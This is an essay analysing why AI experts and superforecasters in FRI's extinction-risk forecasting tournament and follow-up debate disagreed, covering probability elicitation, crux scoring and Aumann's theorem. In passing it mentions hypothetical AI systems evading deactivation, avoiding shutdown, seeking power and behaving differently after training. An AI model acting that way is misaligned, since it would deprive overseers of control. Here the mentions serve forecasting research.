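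The background material for the AI question may also have influenced answers. It listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One reader thought this list had made the experts reluctant to move far from 5% but had not swayed the superforecasters. The median of the experts' first, private forecasts was 6%, which fits this idea, but many of them probably knew the earlier estimates before the tournament and may have agreed with the reasoning behind them.

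A participant who had put AI extinction at 22% suspected instead that people saw the 10% estimate as the most alarmed position available and didn't want to seem more extreme. If so, the list lowered the experts' median. If it also raised the superforecasters' answers, it made the two groups look closer than they were. The groups would also have looked closer if everyone had moved a quarter of the way towards 5% on a logarithmic scale. Underlying medians of 0.16% and 2.5%, almost sixteenfold apart, would then have become the 0.38% and 3% that FRI recorded.

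Using numbers as labels for phrases like "very unlikely" could also help explain why debate changed forecasts so little. If a forecaster uses 0.1% to mean "very unlikely", an argument could triple her sense of the danger and she may still consider it very unlikely, so she has no reason to enter a new number. This can't fully explain the superforecasters' answers. Their median for 2100 was 3,800 times their median for 2030, so many of them must have been using the scale to distinguish one small risk from another.

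### Testing methods on risks with known answers

The direct test would be to show superforecasters and experts the list of rare events. FRI had not done this when 80,000 Hours interviewed Karger in September 2024, though he said it might. No test of either group seems to have been published since.

A year earlier, FRI had set out a broader programme in a post, in which Morris explained that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it, so asking the question can distort the answer. According to the post, this matters for policy. Some advocates of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should avoid a possible disaster even when its probability is uncertain, argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Governments would then prepare for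 a risk a thousand times greater than the one forecast.

FRI planned to test whether good forecasters can tell such numbers apart. It would check whether their judgments of very rare events contradicted one another, and how accurate they were in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. It was also testing new ways of asking, and the post suggested one from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as brightness. A researcher names a known risk, such as a lightning strike, and asks whether the new risk is higher or lower, rather than asking for a number straight away.

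Karger tried something similar on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He asked for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger believed the true figure was about 1 in 50,000, so the error shrank from at least 20-fold to 1.4-fold.

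In this case the reference point raised the estimate, whereas the public's estimates of extinction fell after they saw the list. The reference point helped because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning. It doesn't help someone who has no idea whether AI extinction is more likely than a lightning death. Karger acknowledged that one person's success doesn't show that the method works on average.

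Pavel Atanasov, a co-author of the 2022 plan for the tournament, was leading a large experiment on this problem. It tested which ways of asking about low and middling probabilities produced more accurate answers. Questions about deaths from lightning or falling fridges suit this purpose because published data give a rough answer that most people don't know. By September 2024 the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people. Some methods were doing better than others, but Karger didn't name them and wasn't sure the result would last. He also didn't know whether careful thought produced more accurate forecasts than a quick guess.

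Rodriguez doubted that lessons from lightning would carry over to AI, which has no record of past extinctions to count. Karger agreed that the two cases differ but proposed moving from one to the other in steps. For instance, researchers could ask about the chance of dying from lightning 50 years from now, when past data would still be relevant but new technology might have changed the rate. He suggested that, until such work is done, researchers who put the XPT's forecasts into economic models should allow for extra uncertainty.

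Readers of FRI's plans proposed other methods. Forecasters could first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrow it down. An organiser could also show them what their answers imply. For example, a forecaster who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics would learn that she had attributed 80% of the risk to natural pandemics, and could revise either figure.

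A reader also proposed breaking extinction into smaller questions, and expected this to lower the estimates. Some participants had already put their own numbers into the structure of a forecast by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps. One participant suspected that this method tends to produce answers near 5% whatever the true probability, because people who can't picture a step clearly move their estimates towards 50%. For example, six steps at 60% each give 4.7%.

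Telling people the probability of each separate path to an outcome can also lower their estimate of the outcome itself. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed earlier experiments that had shown this effect, and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of it. A few such people can pull down an average but barely move a median. By contrast, about half the respondents in FRI's public survey gave an answer of 1 in 30 million or lower, since that was the median.

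### What the questions counted

Two forecasters can also give different numbers because they interpret the question differently. FRI's long definitions reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The superforecaster who included alien invasion in his estimate of natural extinction also considered including the risk that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone will switch off, but left it out because he decided it was too hard to estimate. A participant who included it could have given a much higher number while agreeing with him about every other risk.

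Forecasts also depended on what counted as "human." On a question about how many people would be born in the future, the same superforecaster gave a 50% chance of reaching 30 billion births. If he had counted the transhuman beings he regards as humanity's descendants, his answer would have been closer to 10⁵⁰. The questions about economic growth above 15% a year also covered only the human economy, narrowly defined. In principle, an economy of digital minds could double every month and the official answer would still be no, though he thought this far-fetched.

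Another question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI existed. If he didn't make his view clear, a panel of experts would guess it. The superforecaster wondered what would happen if an AI disaster killed the panel, or if experts abandoned the term AGI for several more precise ones. Forecasters who expected the same technology could reasonably give different dates.

On AI risk, the most important distinction was between extinction and loss of control. If AI systems took power permanently but left a million people alive, FRI would not have counted it as extinction. A reader of Hadshar's post asked why the tournament had left out such outcomes, and the reply was a guess that FRI had chosen extinction and catastrophe because they were easier to define. An expert who mainly feared permanent loss of control had no question about it to answer, and that fear might have raised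 her forecast of extinction.

The threshold of 5,000 survivors could have misled people in a similar way. A reader of FRI's plans suspected that many forecasters were imagining the death of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. With a world population of 8 billion, that would leave 800,000 to 80 million people alive, at least 160 times the threshold for extinction. The reader suggested asking about several levels of loss between 10% and the 99.99994% that FRI's definition required.

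Both groups read the same definitions, so these ambiguities could widen the gap only if experts tended to interpret the definitions more broadly than superforecasters did. Even then, the ambiguities would not explain why the groups also disagreed about catastrophe, since a forecaster could answer that question without deciding how few survivors would count as extinction.

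## The follow-up debate between 22 committed opponents

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller study that corrected several of the XPT's weaknesses. It covered only AI, and participants talked on video calls as well as in written threads. FRI called it an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

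*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how FRI chose 11 people for each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned side, FRI wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them, and FRI found others among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. FRI hoped these recruits would answer the complaint that nobody in the XPT could make the case for AI risk well.

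Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

FRI paid participants by the hour and asked them to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Sceptics had more to do because FRI asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

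Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views, which the XPT had never required, and then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also started discussions on the online forum and stepped in when a few of those discussions turned combative.

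### How far the forecasts moved

Published accounts of the study give two pairs of medians. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the concerned side was at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, which were the starting medians. The report's abstract gives the final medians, 20% and 0.12%.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants' median | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
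| Ratio of odds | 333 | 208 |

The gap fell by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% on a logarithmic scale. Even that small change was not all due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

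Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. But the sceptics' average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had joined adversarial collaborations in other fields said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. By that standard, FRI's participants were not unusually stubborn, since 11 of the 22 moved towards the other side, though most of those 11 didn't move far. One concerned participant lowered a forecast from 60% to 30%, but another went only from 21% to 18%.

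The two sides also disagreed about disasters that would leave many survivors. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. The ratio of their odds is about 47, far smaller than the ratio for existential catastrophe, so some of the disagreement, but not most of it, was about whether an AI could kill the last survivors.

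### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. Participants might have engaged too little with one another's arguments, expected different things from AI by 2030, expected different things after that, or disagreed about matters much broader than AI. Karger concluded that lack of engagement and short-run expectations did not explain the disagreement, and that significant evidence supported the other two explanations.

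To check engagement, FRI asked everyone afterwards for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants summarised the sceptical case much as the sceptics did: extinction would take many separate failures, killing everybody is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics summarised the concerned case about as well, citing rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to cut corners, and instrumental convergence on goals such as avoiding shutdown.

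The two sides did not summarise each other's arguments perfectly. Sceptics often said that one of the best arguments for concern was that society should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely, but few concerned participants used that argument. Several sceptics argued that 2100 was too soon for an AI able to cause extinction, but the list FRI compiled from the concerned side's summaries has no separate entry for this. At least one concerned participant, however, called the time it takes to build AI into the economy the sceptics' most interesting point.

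Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other side and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. Some participants still thought their opponents had misunderstood them or got facts wrong.

FRI's report calls this "moderate evidence" against poor engagement in its summary and "strong evidence" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because FRI had no comparison group that spent less time on the debate, and someone can repeat an argument accurately without working through why others find it convincing. But critics who blame a lack of engagement now have to say how much would be enough. Karger pointed out that participants had spent up to 100 hours on the subject, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 would have brought agreement.

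### How FRI scored a crux

If the two sides disagreed because they expected different things from AI by 2030, events would eventually show which side was right, and the other could update. Karger said this was the explanation he was saddest not to find strong evidence for.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. For each event C, a participant gave the probability that it would happen and her forecast of existential catastrophe, U, if it did. FRI then worked out what her forecast should be if the event did not happen:

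P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The *value of information* of a question is the average amount by which its answer would change her forecast. FRI measured the size of a change from an old forecast p to a new forecast q as

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is how much she would expect her logarithmic score to improve by using the new forecast instead of the old one. Averaging over the two possible answers gives

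value = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + [1 − P(C)] × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

A forecaster who is nearly certain has little left to learn, so FRI also expressed each question's value as a percentage of the most any question could be worth to her, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and gives some event a 35% chance. She would raise her estimate to 28% if the event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The question of whether it will happen is worth about 2% of the maximum to her, which is about what FRI's best cruxes for the concerned side typically scored.

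### Why an alarming event can have little expected value

One of the strongest cruxes FRI asked about was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests whether leading AI systems could be dangerous.

The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would respond to it by raising the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A tenfold increase is a large change of mind. But a sceptic with these numbers who learns that no evaluator has found such abilities should lower her forecast only to

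(0.1% − 1% × 1%) / 99% = 0.091%

She already expected to hear this, so she learns almost nothing from it. Her two possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one. A 1% chance of rising by 0.9 percentage points therefore balances a 99% chance of falling by about 0.009 points.

The table shows how the question's value would change if a sceptic at 0.1% thought the finding more likely but would still raise their estimate to 1% in response to it.

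| Her chance of the finding | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.091% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.053% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0% | 29% |

Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% if a particular finding came in. She can't consistently give that finding more than a 10% chance, because her forecast without it would then have to be negative. Anyone who puts a risk at 0.1% must therefore think it unlikely that she will ever put it at 1%.

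Sceptics may therefore respond to evidence even when its value of information is low. Rosenberg and colleagues use "red flags" to mean events that would greatly worry people if they happened, however unlikely they are. Another red flag for the sceptics was two disasters caused by AI, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second ten times worse. The median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, but if it happened would raise their estimate of AI risk to 1.3%, which is still far below the concerned side's 20%.

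### What the best crux would settle

Some cruxes are informative for one person but do nothing to reduce the disagreement between two people. So FRI also estimated how much each question would narrow or widen the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. By its estimates, the METR question, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, would narrow the disagreement most for 49 pairs. No other question would do so for more than seven.

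Two participants whom FRI calls Blake and Yael were the median pair on this question.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

FRI combined the two sides' estimates of the finding's probability using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. The report gives 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.22, apparently because FRI measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converted the result. Both reductions are consistent with Karger's summary that the best crux closes about one point of a gap of about 25.

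A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would move closer only if evaluators found nothing and Yael became less worried.

Such questions can rarely be expected to produce much agreement, for a mathematical reason. Each person's expected later forecast equals their present one, so if Blake and Yael had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap between them could not have shrunk. A question can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is and agree, at least roughly, on what it would mean.

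Many questions failed to narrow the disagreement because the two sides would draw different conclusions from the same answer. For the concerned side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. FRI expected the answer to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

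Sceptics were most interested in whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their views by 2030, new evidence would be the reason. They doubt that participants were simply deferring to superforecasters.

The median person on either side would learn nothing about existential risk from several popular topics, including US economic growth above 4% a year, a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, and AI becoming a partisan issue. FRI also asked whether AI would solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems that were then unsolved. Sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned side did (20% against 10%), but the median sceptic would also learn nothing about existential risk from it.

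These results count against the idea that the dispute was mainly about the next few years, but they don't rule it out. FRI scored each question separately and did not ask about combinations. If evaluators found dangerous abilities, AI systems wrote better AI systems, and developers shut down a model for seeking power, the three events together might change minds far more than any one of them. Adding up the separate scores would not measure this combined effect, because the events would probably occur together.

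People may also be poor at predicting how they would react. With ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant said that a pair of growing AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%. With an hour, the median was 17%, below their starting forecast, perhaps because some expected the disasters to provoke a strong response. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet during the same two months three of them lowered their forecasts because governments had begun to take AI risk seriously.

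### Searching for cruxes by interview

FRI also looked for cruxes by interviewing people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Interviewers asked each person for a forecast of extinction from AI by 2100, then for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that forecast. They could then ask what would matter next if that event had happened. The answers form a tree in which each event depends on the ones before it.

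The team wrote 75 forecasting questions from these trees, and eight superforecasters rated them. For comparison, the team took the AI questions with the most forecasters on two public forecasting websites. Of 13 questions from the interviews, nine were more informative than any of the ten from the websites. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

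The best question from the interviews, whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively, scored 6.34% of the maximum. A question about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of elections, housing, jobs or their own bank accounts scored 3.55%, and the best question from the websites scored only 0.28%. Careful interviewing clearly produced better questions than picking popular topics, but even the best question removed very little of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

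McCaslin and colleagues found that superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts were more interested in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. Sceptical and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had differed in much the same way. But the superforecasters in the interview study were all fairly sceptical and the experts all highly concerned, so their preferences could have come from either their training or their views on AI. The study also scored questions by how much they would inform one person, which does not show whether they would reduce disagreement between two people.

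### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two sides agreed on more about the distant future than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that somebody would develop it by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88%.

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed both sides about bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction (through misuse, an AI's intention, or an accident), the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

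| When the first bad outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned side put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, which can happen because medians don't have to sum to the overall median. The two sides may therefore have been even closer than in the headline figures.

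80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presented this as evidence that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years. Rodriguez, Karger's interviewer, had often heard people say they weren't worried because society would make AI safe. She concluded that FRI's sceptics lacked that confidence and mainly expected things to take longer to go wrong.

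### Whether the dispute is about timing

Some of the disagreement is clearly about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned side's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered never. One sceptic said that a question about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century would have got a substantially different answer.

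Since the sceptics also expected powerful AI by 2100, most of that delay would have to come after its invention. FRI called three of them to ask why. They made the points about driverless cars and scarce training data already raised in the XPT, and also argued that physical skills are harder for machines to acquire than mental ones. Sceptics gave a 20% chance, and concerned participants 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because of cost or a collective decision.

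Displacement is an ambiguous milestone, though. Some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the term covers people who choose to follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests, or people who gradually merge with machines.

The two sides also expected different kinds of harm, which timing can't explain. The concerned side's medians for the three routes to extinction before 2100 were 12% for an AI that intends it, 3% for an AI that causes it by accident and 0.5% for human misuse of AI. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Extinction made up roughly 44% of the concerned side's total probability for bad outcomes this century, but less than 1% of the sceptics'. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned side to people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse (4%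 against 2%).

If extinction's share of bad outcomes stayed the same for the whole thousand years, the sceptics' 30% chance of a bad outcome would include about a 0.2% chance of extinction, and the concerned side's 40% would include about 18%. The sceptics' share would probably rise over time, because they expected AI to gain power after 2100. But it would have to rise enormously for the two sides to be expecting the same disaster on different dates.

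Much of the remaining disagreement was about what goals an AI would have. Sceptics thought the range of possible goals was huge and that killing everyone would help achieve few of them. They also argued that violence is risky and uses resources, and that AI systems trained on human writing would probably pick up human values. Concerned participants answered that a system can imitate people in training without sharing their motives, then behave differently in a new situation. They also expected that someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and doubted that more cautious systems could stop it.

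Participants disagreed about how likely rapid economic growth was and what it would imply about existential risk. Concerned participants put the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 at between 15% and 75%, while sceptics put it at between 0.1% and 11.2%. Across both sides, ten people thought such growth would indicate higher existential risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people could control very capable AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was close.

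### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that arguments about AI often turned into arguments about how to predict anything unusual. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades. Concerned participants thought the same of the claim that humans will keep flourishing beside something more intelligent, because many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived.

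One participant described the two sides as multiplying different probabilities. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. Five such things, each with a 30% chance, give a risk of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Concerned participants list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Five of these, each with a 95% chance, give a 77% chance of survival (0.95⁵) and a 23% risk of extinction. The inputs are invented and none is extreme, yet the results are close to the two sides' forecasts. Another fact about AI might change one of the inputs, but it would not show which list to start with.

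The XPT provides some evidence that the difference extends beyond AI, because people who were worried about AI also tended to give higher forecasts for other risks, such as nuclear war, which their views on machine learning cannot explain. Karger suggested that people might differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect regulators to respond to danger. The follow-up provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Concerned participants gave an 11.5% chance that two major powers would declare war and fight for at least a year by 2030, while sceptics gave 2%. Their forecasts of an armed conflict between China and Taiwan were closer, with concerned participants at 30% and sceptics at 25%.

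The experts' forecasts for asteroids and other natural causes matched the superforecasters', though a general belief in fragility should have raised those forecasts too. The results fit better with differences in how much people trust reasoning about events that have no track record. The correlation could also arise because some people write down larger numbers than others for any small probability, or because people who join a community concerned with existential risk learn its estimates for several risks together.

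A harder objection is that "worldview" may only be a label for whatever the other three explanations don't account for. FRI did not measure participants' worldviews before the debate and use them to predict their forecasts. Its researchers read the arguments, noticed patterns and said that a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of the project. They also reasoned that people who disagreed only about facts would change their minds when they learned new ones. But they acknowledged that participants had received little new evidence, so the lack of movement can't show that new facts would not have persuaded them.

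The worldview explanation only labels the disagreement unless it also predicts something. FRI proposed testing whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrust them in other debates, and whether that distrust is correlated with accurate forecasting. If sceptics judged such arguments about, say, economics or biology the same way as everyone else, this version of the explanation would be wrong.

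Researchers can also split a worldview into smaller claims. *Why They Disagree*, a study of conversations about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. For FRI's participants, the meaning of "powerful AI" would be a definitional premise, the extinction record of large mammals a factual one, and the claim that most goals lead an AI to seek power a causal one. Moral premises seem to have divided the participants least. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

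FRI's choice of participants also made agreement less likely. It picked the sceptics from XPT participants who had had months to hear the case for AI risk and still put the chance of extinction below 1%. It picked their opponents because it expected them to put it above 10%. This is a sensible way to find out what divides committed people, but it selects for those whom earlier arguments had failed to move. FRI did not set out to recruit people between 1% and 10%, on whom a good argument might have had more effect.

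## Whether rational forecasters should have converged

In the 2023 report, Karger and his co-authors asked why "rational forecasters" had not converged after months of debate. In their journal article two years later, they suggested that the participants may not have been rational in the way the question assumed. They wrote that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents patiently weighing weak evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were boundedly rational people who looked for evidence that confirmed their views and worried less about an embarrassing score the further away the forecasted date was.

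A Bayesian agent starts with a probability, the *prior*, and revises it into a *posterior* according to how strongly each new piece of evidence favours one possibility over another. A boundedly rational person has limited time, memory and attention, and relies on shortcuts. The article contrasts the two on the assumption that Bayesian agents who talked for four months would have ended up closer together. A theorem gives the conditions under which that is true.

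### Aumann's agreement theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who meet certain conditions cannot knowingly disagree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* lists the conditions as identical priors and common knowledge of each other's posteriors and rationality. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

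The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann puts the risk of extinction at q₁ and Ben puts it at q₂. Let M be the set of all situations consistent with what is common knowledge. The different bodies of evidence that Ann might have divide M into parts A₁, A₂ and so on. She must report q₁ in every part, because otherwise her answer would not be common knowledge. The probability of extinction across the whole of M is therefore

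P(extinction | M) = Σ P(Aᵢ | M) × q₁ = q₁

The same reasoning applied to Ben's evidence gives q₂. Since they share a prior, P(extinction | M) is a single number, so q₁ and q₂ must be equal.

Aumann's proof doesn't explain how two people's estimates would become common knowledge. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that taking turns announcing them is enough. Each announcement rules out some of the evidence the speaker might have had, and the listener revises accordingly. If the number of possibilities is finite, the estimates eventually stop changing. By then they are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

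The shared answer need not be a compromise. Suppose Ann says 6% and Ben says 0.5%, the two groups' medians before the debate, and that they formed these views from the same prior and independent evidence. Combining the evidence gives

combined odds = (Ann's odds × Ben's odds) / prior odds

| Shared prior | Estimate after combining the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24% |
| 1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 0.29% |

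If both started at 0.1%, each has found evidence that the risk is higher, and together they should be more worried than either was alone. If both started at 10%, each has found reassuring evidence, and they should end below Ben's figure. Karger made a related point in the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), when he warned against assuming that the true risk lies between the two groups' forecasts.

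People can also agree without using everything they know. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a coin, look only at their own, and estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50% whatever they saw, so they agree at once but learn nothing about each other's coin. If they had said "heads" or "tails" instead, they would have known whether the coins matched. *Tell Me Why* (2025) shows with a Bayesian model that sharing rationales as well as beliefs helps a group combine more of its information, and do so faster. XPT participants had both one another's forecasts and rationales, so poor access to reasons would not by itself have kept Bayesian agents from converging.

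### The conditions in the tournament

The participants almost certainly did not share a prior. People in the follow-up debate started from quite different assumptions about what is normal for a species. One XPT participant remembered a teammate who believed that humanity could not be wiped out unless God decided to end the world, and facts about machine learning do little to change a belief like that. The participants' private first forecasts don't measure their priors, because those forecasts already reflected years of reading.

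Different priors could in principle explain the whole result without anyone having been irrational. If people share all their evidence and agree on how much each piece counts, the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the ratio of their final odds equals the ratio of their prior odds. On this reading, the AI experts' and superforecasters' prior odds were about eightfold apart. Evidence that only one side had added a further factor of about 1.6, which the debate removed, lowering the ratio from 12.7 to 8.1. But nobody measured the priors, so this account has the same weakness as the worldview explanation.

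Participants' posteriors were hardly common knowledge either. Participants saw other teams' forecasts only in the fourth stage. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. If they still did so after the teams had exchanged forecasts, they did not know the others' posteriors, which common knowledge requires.

Participants also did not assume that the others were rational. People on both sides thought their opponents knew too little about AI, and some had seen teammates give impossible answers. One superforecaster suspected that most of the people he saw change their minds were uninformed and were following others who were also uninformed. Someone who believes this has no reason to treat another person's estimate as a summary of good evidence.

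The theorem therefore can't show that the participants were irrational. The article's contrast is also incomplete, because Bayesian agents with different priors and a low opinion of one another's judgment could have talked for four months and changed their forecasts very little.

### Moving towards an equally reliable opponent

Philosophers have proposed a less demanding standard. They call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well informed and equally likely to judge it correctly. According to the *equal weight view*, someone who finds that a peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own.

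David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split the bill evenly, and each works out the share in their head. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither should be confident of being right, even the one who is, because each knows that the other is no more likely to make a mistake. But if one friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the other could reasonably have ignored it.

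The main reply is that people can judge from the reasoning itself who is more reliable on this occasion. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has argued that if one person assessed the evidence properly and the other did not, the first has no duty to move halfway toward the other's view. The diners had only two totals to compare, whereas XPT participants could read each other's working. A superforecaster who found that an AI expert had taken a number from Toby Ord's book learned something about how much independent evidence that number contained. An AI expert who met someone mystified by the idea of a machine understanding causes learned something about how reliable that person was on AI.

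Forecasters evaluate the other side's reasoning with the same judgment that is in dispute. If a sceptic's standards for a convincing mechanism are too strict, she will find the experts' arguments weak and decide that they are not her peers, without noticing her error. Both sides did give their opponents' judgment less weight, and at least one of them was probably wrong to do so.

The two groups' track records gave participants little help in deciding whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own field, but those results came years after the debate and concern short-run questions. In 2022, participants could only guess what kind of skill the extinction question called for. Karger thought superforecasters' records were a reason to trust them,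 unless AI was changing so fast that only people at the frontier could follow it. One reader of the results similarly argued for experts on the grounds that most people absorb some geopolitics from the news and can start from the rates of past events, but neither is true of AI. Another replied that extinction by AI would involve a struggle with humanity, and that someone who builds language models is no authority on how governments and armies would respond.

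If each group is more reliable about a different part of the question, deferring to the better group on each part need not produce a forecast halfway between theirs. In the survey, AI experts gave a 20% chance that AGI would arrive and a 6% chance of extinction if it did, which multiply to 1.2%, while superforecasters gave 13% and 1%, which multiply to 0.13%. Combining the experts' figure for arrival with the superforecasters' figure for extinction, for example, gives 0.2%, which is much closer to the superforecasters' result.

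| Whose view of the arrival of AGI | Whose view of what follows | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Superforecasters | 0.13% |
| AI experts | Superforecasters | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters | AI experts | 0.78% |
| AI experts | AI experts | 1.2% |

A superforecaster could accept everything the experts believed about the pace of AI progress and raise her estimate only from 0.13% to 0.2%. To get near 1%, she would also have to defer to them about the consequences of that progress. AI researchers are the better guides to those consequences if they depend on how a trained system behaves, but superforecasters may be better if they depend on how states react to a threat.

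### What averaging would have produced

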